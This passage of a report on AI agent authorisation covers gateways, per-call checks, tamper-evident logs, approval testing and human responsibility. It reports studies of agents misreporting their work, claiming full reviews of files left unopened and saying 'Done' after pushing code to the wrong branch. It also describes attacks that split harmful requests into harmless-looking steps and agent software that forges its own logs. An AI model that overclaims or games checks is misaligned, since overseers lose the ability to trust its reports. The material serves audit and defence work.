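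The proposed project covers agents used inside organisations for office work, security and software development. It initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, as well as systems that only retrieve documents or generate text. This makes the project more manageable, but it postpones cases like the shopper's shirt, in which the customer, the AI provider and the shop belong to different organisations.

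The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference session. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agent identity. By mid-November it had also released a summary of the responses, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI". NIST plans to produce a practical guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories. A firm that needs to connect agents now must choose from the existing standards.

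### Connecting more agents and tools

The count of 177,436 public agent tools that Surapani and colleagues cite comes from Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Two-thirds of the tools were for software development. Using downloads to estimate usage, Stein also found that the share of tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool, and the study excludes private tools. Still, the increase suggests that developers increasingly want agents to act as well as read.

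AI also helps write these tools. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. A firm can therefore add connections faster than its security staff can review them.

Suppose the invoice firm has eight AI assistants and 25 services. Connecting every assistant directly to every service takes 8 × 25 = 200 links. With one gateway between them, the firm needs only 8 + 25 = 33. Adding a ninth assistant then takes one new link instead of 25. If replacing the key for one link takes 15 minutes, replacing every key takes 50 hours without the gateway and just over eight with it.

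The saving is large only if most assistants need most services. If each assistant needs just four, separate connections require 32 links, while a gateway connected to everything requires 33. With a gateway, the firm still has to decide which of the 200 combinations of assistant and service to allow, and block the rest.

Any hop in the chain can lose the identity of the person who started the request. If each hop preserves it 98% of the time, and failures are independent, five hops preserve it 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵). Of 2,000 payments a month, about 192 would reach the bank connection without a reliable link to a person. To preserve identity across all five hops 99% of the time, each hop would have to preserve it about 99.8% of the time.

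In practice, failures probably won't be independent. A badly designed connection may lose the person's identity every time, while the others always preserve it. Such a failure is easier to fix than a random one, because a single test request through each route would find it.

### The gateway as a single point of failure

A gateway can check every request and record both the person and the agent. South also describes how a gateway can connect modern agents to older services by checking a detailed token and replacing it with the simple key that the older service expects. Because the older service receives only the gateway's key, the gateway has the only record of who made the request. If the firm loses that record, it can't tell who made the request, just as with a shared service account.

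Like a shared approval service, the gateway concentrates risk. If it works 99.9% of the time, all eight assistants lose access to all 25 services for about 43 minutes a month. A second copy on another server can take over after a crash, but it won't help if both copies follow the same faulty rule. An attacker who controls the gateway may be able to use every key it stores.

The firm can limit the damage by leaving the bank key with the executor, so someone who took over the gateway would still need a valid approval or standing permission to send money. Services that can read Priya's token should check it too, instead of trusting every request from the gateway.

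Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, argues that even a reliable gateway isn't enough if agents pass through it only once. Suppose one agent retrieves sales figures, another retrieves staff records, and a third combines them into an answer. A check at the start doesn't establish whether the third agent may see both sets of data, or whether the user may see the result. Tallam wants a check every time an agent retrieves data, delegates work or combines results, and calls the general problem authorisation propagation.

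These questions would remain even if nobody could trick a model through prompt injection. Permissions can become outdated when, for example, an employee moves to another team while an agent is working for them. Tallam compares constant checking to web encryption, which companies once used only for sensitive pages and now use almost everywhere. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because encrypting a page doesn't require understanding it, while checking an agent's work requires knowing what the person authorised. Tallam asserts that checking everything costs less than deciding what to check, but doesn't measure the cost of writing and maintaining the rules.

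### Checking each call when it happens

Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of mechanism against seven requirements for agent authorisation, and concluded that the main unsolved problems are enforcing permissions when each call is made and limiting the combined effect of permitted actions. Their ratings cover only the literature they reviewed, so a company may have solved some of these problems without publishing its solution.

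Several research systems can already check an agent's tool calls before they run. The difficulty is ensuring that every call in every product goes through such a check, and that the check has enough information. The big cloud providers let a firm specify which tools an agent may use, but Surapani and colleagues found that these permissions don't record which user's task a call belongs to. A firm can use them to let the payment agent call the executor, but not to check whether a payment is the one Priya requested.

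Choosing where to put the check also involves a compromise. Software next to the model has access to Priya's full request, but the agent may be able to bypass that software and reach a service by another route. The service itself can stop any request it receives, but the request often contains only a credential and an instruction. The firm therefore needs to send the details of the task with the request, so that the executor can use them in its final decision. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, since different information is available at each place.

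### Limiting what permitted actions add up to

Checking every call still doesn't prevent harm from a combination of calls. Database researchers have studied a simple version of this problem for decades. Suppose a payroll system refuses to show anyone's salary but will show the total for any group of four or more. Two permitted queries could show that five people earn £215,000 in total and that four of them earn £171,000, which reveals that the fifth earns £44,000.

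A database can sometimes prevent this by tracking earlier questions or adding small random errors to its answers. Agents are harder to restrict because they combine different kinds of information in ordinary language. An agent at the invoice firm could read the directors' travel expenses, their calendars and a lawyer's invoice, and work out which company the directors plan to buy. Each document might be suitable for the agent's work, but only the directors should know the conclusion.

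Attackers can exploit this. Tallam cites a study in which splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. In another study Tallam cites, software that tracked how each tool call depended on earlier ones raised compliance with security policies from 48% to 93%. But someone still has to write a policy that forbids the combination of steps. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that could calculate from a person's task how much an agent should be able to learn or do in total.

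Reviewing every combination of services in advance quickly becomes impractical as the number of services grows. With 25 services there are 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three, even ignoring the order and contents of the calls. An agent with access to only four services has six pairs and four groups of three, which someone at the firm could review in an afternoon.

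## Recording approvals and testing that they work

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, but an investigator still has to find out what it did. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. To do better, a firm has to keep the right records of each agent action. It also has to test its approval step, because a record that a manager clicked "Reject" doesn't show that the software stopped.

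### What to record for each action

An investigator needs eight things to reconstruct a payment:

| Item | What to keep | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What started the work, who asked for it and when | The program that received it |
| Proposal | Every version, with its exact target and values | The proposal store |
| Sources read | The documents and register entries the model saw, with a hash of each | The program that fetched them |
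| Policy version | The rule that applied, and the releases of the workflow and the model | The checking code |
| Approver | The person's identity and how they logged in | The login service |
| Decision | Approval, refusal or withdrawal, with the time and the card the person saw | The approval service |
| Call sent | The complete instruction | The executor |
| Effect observed | What happened to the money | The bank |

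*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records much the same items. It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an investigator can see whether they differ.

Many logs leave out the values. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can count such calls but can't work out what any of them did. Draft standards have a similar weakness. Munoz notes that an early internet draft on agent authorisation requires a log to record the agent, the person it acts for, the tool and the requested action, but doesn't define a signed record of the decision. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the September 2026 version still doesn't require the values that determine an action's effect, such as the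 recipient. Under those rules, the invoice firm could record that its workflow requested a payment without recording the amount or the account.

Separate, named fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for one safety check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

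### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i in a standard format, and ‖ means the program joins the two before hashing them. If someone changes entry 40 from £4,180 to £1,480, the entry no longer matches h₄₀. If they also recalculate h₄₀, h₄₁ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

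Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash. An outsider can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash they received earlier, so the invoice firm could send its latest hash to its auditor every hour. A plain hash chain also leaves the last entry unprotected, because no later hash covers it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log, the chain revealed every change except the one to the last entry. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 fixed this. They also published a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This could help companies that don't trust each other, but a firm that already has an auditor can use something simpler.

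A chain can also lose its newest entries in a crash and still pass every check, because the remaining links are intact. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested this with software that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. In one set-up, the database reported each decision as saved before writing it to disk. Crashes in five runs lost the records of seven decisions that the software had already sent out, and every chain still passed verification.

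In the main set-up, the software saved each decision to disk before sending an answer. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision the software returned was in the log. Waiting for the disk limited one customer to about 58 decisions a second on a laptop. At that speed, the software could decide on the invoice firm's 2,000 monthly payments in about 35 seconds.

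The log contained 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them. An "allowed" entry therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, so the firm has to record the effect separately.

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote an entry. A signature links the entry to a key, such as the one registered to Helen Marsh, the finance manager. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, more cryptography can't prove that she intended what followed.

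### Why one log isn't enough

Hash chains and signatures can't reveal that an entry was false when it was logged. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent write false records in 28 runs. In half of them it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a made-up sentence. All 28 records passed the software's own hash-chain check. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

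Records can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or a similar problem, tool calls were missing from 19 of 28 records, all of which looked complete.

Careful reading often misses altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked three AI models to find the altered copies. Two of the models detected 49% of them. The third detected 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered. Human readers detected 37% of the altered copies.

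A second log worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept it outside the agent's own software, recording the messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared the two logs to find missing and invented entries. In one test, whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about 84 genuine records. The method still depends on an honest operator, since someone who controls both logs can make them agree.

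Zhao proves that without an independent record, nobody can confirm that every action had approval. Suppose the firm's log shows two payments, both approved. There may have been only those two, or the software may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the log can't tell whether every payment had approval.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. One payment from the firm's software is enough if it appears on the bank statement and nothing in a complete log of approvals and standing permissions covers it. The invoice firm should therefore match its records against the bank statement in both directions every day.

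### The model's account of itself

An agent usually finishes with a report on what it has done, and a busy manager might accept that report as the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files and compared their final reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the report claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

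*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that overstated success was the most common kind of inaccurate claim, with 235 claims (69.3%). In one case, an agent reported "Done" after sending its code to the wrong branch of a project, so the person who asked for the change never received it.

A model's account of its reasons is even harder to check. The logs can show which documents the model received and what it did next, but as *From Evidence to Action* (2026) points out, they can't show which information the model relied on. In an example from *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers made an agent accept a premise that denied human-caused climate change. Its final answer barely changed, so its written reasoning apparently didn't determine the answer.

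An investigator can learn more by changing the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to find out why a model misdescribed a short piece of code. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when two values were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". When they applied the method to models that show their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict from that reasoning.

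If the invoice firm wants to know why its model labelled a bad invoice "match", it can rerun the original input with one detail changed at a time. To do this, it needs the stored documents and the same version of the model.

### Storage and privacy

The basic records take up very little space. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 1.1 kilobytes for a compressed record of eight events, so 2,000 payments a month would need just over two megabytes. Storing the documents and other text that the model reads could increase this 10 to 100 times. Some frameworks keep much more by default. In tests for *The Hidden Footprint* (2026), the LangGraph framework stored 5.1 megabytes each time an agent answered questions about files. At that rate, 2,000 runs would fill about ten gigabytes, which is still cheap to store but tedious to search.

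Privacy is a bigger problem. A self-employed supplier's invoices may include a home address and a personal bank account. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) notes that a tamper-evident log collects such data in the part of the system that is hardest to change. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's requests to delete their data. The paper recommends logging only what is essential and setting a date for deleting old logs.

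A firm can store a hash in place of the personal data, and an auditor who has the original invoice can check it against the hash. But according to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), once the firm erases the original, the auditor can no longer reconstruct what the decision was about. A plain hash also gives little protection to short values. A British account number has eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

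A firm can also encrypt the personal data and keep it outside the chain, which then contains only hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the operator can clear the encrypted data without deleting any entries, so the chain still verifies. If each entry has its own encryption key, as in the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the firm can give an auditor the keys to three entries and keep the others private. But the firm under investigation usually holds the keys, and could destroy one to hide evidence. The invoice firm should therefore set a retention period for each field in advance and record every deletion.

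### Reconstructing the £4,180 payment

Suppose an auditor asks who authorised the £4,180 payment to Calder Paper. The bank statement has the reference 20614, which leads to these entries:

| Time | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | Invoice CP-2291 arrives and starts the workflow | Mail server |
| 10:02 | Version 2 proposes £4,180.00 to the account ending 4471, under rule version 7 and register revision 12 | Proposal store |
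| 11:15 | Helen Marsh approves version 2 | Approval service |
| 13:30 | A clerk enters new bank details, creating revision 13 | Supplier register |
| 14:00 | The executor finds the change, stops and cancels version 2 | Executor |
| 14:04 | Version 3 proposes paying the new account | Proposal store |
| 14:20 | Marsh refuses version 3 after phoning Calder Paper | Approval service |
| 14:31 | The clerk restores the old details, creating revision 14 | Supplier register |
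| 14:33 | Version 4 proposes £4,180.00 to the account ending 4471 | Proposal store |
| 14:46 | Priya Shah approves version 4 | Approval service |
| 14:49 | Marsh approves version 4 | Approval service |
| 14:50 | The executor sends version 4 to the bank | Executor |
| 14:51 | £4,180.00 leaves the firm's account for the account ending 4471 | Bank |

The auditor works backwards from the bank's record. Its amount and account match the executor's instruction, whose hash matches version 4. Both signatures cover that hash. Version 4 needed two approvals because the supplier's bank details had recently changed, and neither approver had edited the register. The auditor can also open the invoice, order and delivery note and compare their hashes with the stored ones. The auditor can therefore trace the payment to Shah and Marsh, and through Marsh to the directors who authorised her to spend the firm's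 money.

Without the earlier versions, the auditor would see two approvals by Marsh and one refusal, and might think that she had authorised the payment and then changed her mind, and that the software had ignored her refusal.

Zhao reconstructs the history of an email in a similar way, from the separate logs of the agent, the server that grants permission and the mail gateway. In another of his examples, the agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the complete permission log contained nothing that covered the email, so the email broke the firm's policy whatever the user had meant by clicking. In a third, the firm had lost an hour of the permission log while moving to new storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the missing part might have contained the permission. Similarly, if the invoice firm lost its approval log for 14:49, the auditor should report the loss and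 not accuse anyone of making an unauthorised payment.

### Two tests of an approval

A good record of the Calder Paper payment shows that the approval step worked once, but not what the software would have done if Marsh had refused version 4. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, by Bangjie Deng and colleagues, sets out two properties that an approval step needs and a way to test for them.

Refusal safety means nothing a person has rejected takes effect. A rejected payment that the software sends and then reverses still counts as a failure. Authorisation completeness means everything a person has approved gets done, provided it is still valid and possible. The tester limits the number of steps so the software can't put the work off forever.

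Either property is easy to achieve alone. Deng and colleagues tested a program that never acts and one that carries out every action. The first had perfect refusal safety but completed none of the 100 approved actions, while the second completed every approved action but also carried out all 100 rejected ones.

To see what remains to be done, the software compares the latest decision with the effects so far:

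P(τ) = A_latest(τ) \ done(τ)

Here τ is the history up to that point, P is the set of pending actions, A_latest is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises, and done is the set of actions that have taken effect. The symbol \ means "leaving out". If Marsh approves payments to Calder Paper and a courier but refuses one to a cleaning company, A_latest contains the first two payments. Once Calder Paper has its money, only the courier's payment is pending. If Marsh then withdraws her approval for the courier, nothing is pending, and the software must not pay the courier.

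In the main test, Deng and colleagues set up a situation awaiting a person's decision, then ran it from the same starting state once with Approve and once with Reject. They checked the business data to see whether an order or address had changed, and ignored the model's own account. Because only the decision differed, any difference between the results should come from the decision or from random variation in the model. If an approved action didn't happen, they carried it out on a separate copy to check that it had been possible.

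### What happened at each layer

A decision can lose its effect if the model fails to request an approved action, the framework loses the request, or the workflow ignores the answer. Deng and colleagues tested each of these failures separately.

| Layer | Test | Approved work left undone | Effects that should not have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Three models, 100 cases each | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
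| Framework | Google ADK, two approvals in one combined reply | One of two actions in all 9 runs | None reported |
| Framework | CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Framework | Agno, conditions changed after approval | Not the subject of this test | All 4 transfers with each model |
| Workflow | 59 public workflows | None, since the comparison required that Approve worked | 4 of 59 |

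The cases for the models came from a simulated online shop, where customers cancel orders, exchange items and change addresses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 96 of 100 approvals, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. In one failure, GPT-6.1 Sol cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm, which a shop should arguably want.

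In another 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models completed 3,232, or 97.9%. Restating exactly what the person had approved seemed to help GPT-6.1 Sol, which went from 142 to 150 completions out of 150 on the same tasks. But this result came from only three tasks, and the same wording gave no clear benefit to Claude Haiku 5.5, so a firm shouldn't rely on a better prompt to solve the problem.

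The framework failures were more regular. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can ask for two approvals at once. It carried out both actions if the person sent the approvals separately, but only one if both arrived in the same reply. This failure occurred in all three tasks and with all three models. The records showed two requests and two approvals, so someone who checked only the approvals would have found nothing wrong.

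CrewAI lost approved actions when it resumed after a pause. It still had a record of the approval, but the action was no longer on its list of unfinished steps. After Deng and colleagues repaired the code that tracks those steps, CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph completed all their valid approved actions in a smaller set of tests, so a system can pause for a person without losing approved work.

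In the Agno test, a bank customer approved a transfer on the condition that the account kept a minimum balance. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, but Agno still made the transfer when it resumed. In a related test, a customer withdrew one transfer and approved another in the same message, and Agno made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. So if Marsh changes her mind, she should withdraw her approval in the approval service, where the executor will check it, rather than in a chat with an agent.

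The public workflows were built with n8n, a tool for connecting business software. Three of the four that failed did not check whether the request had been approved. After a rejection, one still sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but a step on that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing this to "Pending" fixed it. All four had a visible approval step, so an inspection that checked only for such a step would have passed them.

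### How much the numbers show

Zero failures in 100 trials doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Deng and colleagues use a standard method called the Wilson interval. When there are no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of its 95% range is:

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96

With 100 trials this is 3.84 ÷ 103.84, or 3.7%. A system that carried out 1% of rejected actions would have a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 5% chance of passing 300.

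| Trials without a failure | Upper limit, Wilson | Upper limit, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The simpler 3/n rule, which the firm can also use to check its standing permissions, gives slightly lower limits because it leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, compared with about 2.5% for the Wilson range. With either method, the firm needs about 300 clean trials to bring the limit near 1%. The three models had 300 clean rejections in total but only 100 each, so the Wilson limit for each model is still 3.7%.

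The calculation assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent. Deng and colleagues ran 100 tasks five times each with every model's original instructions. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.5, the 500 runs would be equivalent to about 167 independent trials. CrewAI's 672 approved runs came from 42 proposals. Its failure on exactly half of them suggests a fault on certain paths through the software, not a 50% chance of failure each time.

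Deng and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results don't show how often approvals fail in ordinary use. They selected n8n workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and could compare only 59 of the 100 they tried. The range for that result is 2.7% to 16.2%, and it applies at best to similar public workflows. The study gives much stronger evidence that these faults exist, because anyone can repeat the tests and see the software act after a rejection.

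### Testing the invoice system

The invoice firm can run its tests on a copy of the system, connected to a test bank that records instructions but moves no money. Before each test, the tester restores the same saved starting state.

| Test | What the tester does | What the test bank should show |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuses the £4,180 payment | Nothing, even after the next payment batch |
| Approve | Approves it from the same starting state | One payment of £4,180.00 to the account ending 4471 |
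| Partly approve | Approves two of three payments and refuses the third, first separately and then in one reply | The two approved payments, once each |
| Withdraw | Approves a payment, withdraws the approval and approves a replacement | Only the replacement |
| Change conditions | Approves a payment, then changes the supplier's bank details | Nothing until someone approves a new version |
| Restart | Approves two payments and stops the software after the first | Both payments, once each |

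The tester should get the result from the test bank, since a success message may be false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an item to an online shop, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order.

It is also worth breaking the copy on purpose, for example by making the executor ignore refusals. If the test still passes, something is wrong with the test. Shaw included a deliberately weakened database for the same reason.

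When a real test fails, the tester compares the decision, the model's request, the executor's instruction and the bank's record, in that order, to find the first mismatch. If the model never requested an approved payment, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. If the model made the request but the executor never received it, the fault is probably in the framework. If a rejected payment reached the bank, the tester should look for a step that doesn't check the decision.

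In the firm's fixed workflow, ordinary code handles everything after the decision, so a path that ignores "Reject" will normally do so every time. Testing each path once therefore reveals more than testing one path 300 times. The tester should combine the tests, for example by restarting the software after a partial approval, and repeat them whenever the firm updates the workflow, the framework or the executor.

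The firm needs more test runs where a model acts on the decision. Suppose its expenses agent receives a manager's answers and chooses which claims to pay. The tester should run about 300 rejections using different claims, and the same number of approvals. At one minute each, the 600 runs would take ten hours of computer time. Even if the agent passes all 300 rejection tests, a true failure rate at the 1.3% limit would mean about three wrongly paid claims a year if managers reject 20 claims a month. To rule that out, the firm can have the executor check each claim against the manager's signed decision, as it does for invoices.

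## Deciding who answers for what was authorised

A payment can go through a well-tested approval step and still be wrong, and the firm then has to decide who answers for it. The trail identifies the person who clicked "Approve". It doesn't show whether she knew enough to see the problem, had time to look for it, or could have refused without getting into trouble. An approver who phoned the supplier leaves the same valid signature as one who had 300 requests to clear before lunch.

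*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 of an agent's proposals a day. Her review is a control, meaning a way to stop or override the system. It doesn't transfer accountability to her, because under European data protection law the organisation that decides how to use the data remains accountable. According to the book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions. For now, a firm has to work out that division itself.

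### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps settle who is responsible. The operator answers for the result if the machine works as the manual describes, because she could predict it, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

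Matthias imagines an office lift that keeps learning from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn. The lift isn't faulty, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

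Much of the argument still applies to the invoice firm's model, because nobody can predict its answer to every invoice, even though it doesn't learn from one invoice to the next. But the argument is a weaker excuse for the firm, which knows the model will misread some invoices, even if it can't know which, and decides what the software may do with a wrong answer. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings. The gap is therefore much narrower for the decision to connect a model to a bank account than for any single output.

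Matthias points out that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance. An insurer could repay the firm's €8,400, but someone would still have to explain to the supplier where the money went.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to describe what people need to remain responsible for such systems. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Like Baum and Laux, they argue that being in the loop isn't enough, since a person's whole job may be to push a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

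Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An invoice model that had learned to label anything with a familiar logo "match" would have the same flaw, and it might perform well for months until someone copied the logo.

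Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who is in a position to understand both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may justifiably hold her responsible. A traceable authorisation is not enough to meet this condition. Helen Marsh's signature shows that she permitted a payment even if she has no idea how the model reads invoices, but the tracing condition is met only if she or someone else involved could understand the system.

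That person needn't be the one closest to the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots, who often have to defer to automatic collision-avoidance systems. A pilot should check before the flight that the system will let him do his job. If he couldn't have discovered that it wouldn't, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

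Making someone responsible by rule doesn't give them the understanding they need. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders could meet the tracing condition just because official procedures made them responsible. A commander would have to judge a weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, among other things. The invoice firm has the same problem on a smaller scale if it makes the finance manager "responsible for AI" but never shows her a test result.

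Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is to blame because of that control. If a dishonest manager set up the invoice software to overpay her friends and it did so reliably, she would be in control of it too.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

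One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and cut corners on valve tests, and other people had designed the control room.

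The legal position in her second case, Air France Flight 447, has changed since she wrote about it. In 2009, ice probably blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew failed to correct the stall that followed. All 228 people on board died. In 2023 a French court acquitted the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus. The court found that both had made errors but saw no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted them of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). According to Airways, the appeals judges thought the companies should have dealt sooner with the known icing problem and with inadequate pilot training. Both companies said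 they would appeal.

Investigators had recovered the flight recorders in 2011, so both courts had an unusually detailed record of what the crew did. But the courts disagreed about how much the companies' earlier decisions had mattered, which they could not determine from a cockpit recording.

Limiting a reviewer's choices doesn't necessarily make people hold anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave people overseeing an AI system one, two, four or six possible interventions. The number of options didn't affect how responsible the participants considered the AI or its developer. A firm that limits what its reviewers can do should therefore state who becomes responsible instead.

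### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can create crumple zones. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made without human involvement, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required involvement to be "meaningful". He found that most research contradicted the assumption, shared by all three approaches, that people can reliably correct an algorithm. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more.

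Green's second objection is that these rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people and then, when critics point out its errors, reply that a person makes the final decision. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the software was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives were closest to the arrest, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the software.

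Green wants agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in two stages before they use it, rather than simply removing the people who oversee it. First, the agency writes a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in practice. The evidence should come from experiments, initially with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

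The invoice firm's board could adopt the first stage. Before the software pays anyone, the person proposing its use would have to show how many planted bad invoices the firm's own reviewers catch.

### Replies to Green

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence more mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and a method in which software gives a person a short list of possible answers, chosen so that the right one is very likely to be on it. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the list were more accurate.

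They argue that oversight works when the overseer can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. They say the first three conditions are also enough to make her morally responsible. If that is right, a firm can't fairly blame a reviewer it has put in a position where review can't work. The third condition includes being able to pay attention, so a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander doesn't meet it.

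This is a useful answer to Green's first objection, because it describes what to fix. But it doesn't show that many workplaces meet the conditions, and the low catch rates among Anthropic's testers suggest that some don't. It also doesn't answer Green's second objection, that even perfect reviewers would make it harder to challenge a system that nobody should use, such as one for mass surveillance.

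Green's evidence comes mostly from people who review predictions, such as judges reading risk scores. A finance manager's approval also authorises a payment, even if she catches few errors. Green's argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat approval as a safeguard against errors, but a weaker reason to abolish it.

His alternative could fail in the same way as the reviews he criticises. A board or council that receives a 200-page report on an algorithm may approve it as quickly as a tired clerk approves a payment. But his alternative does at least give the decision to people who can refuse the whole system.

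### What EU law requires

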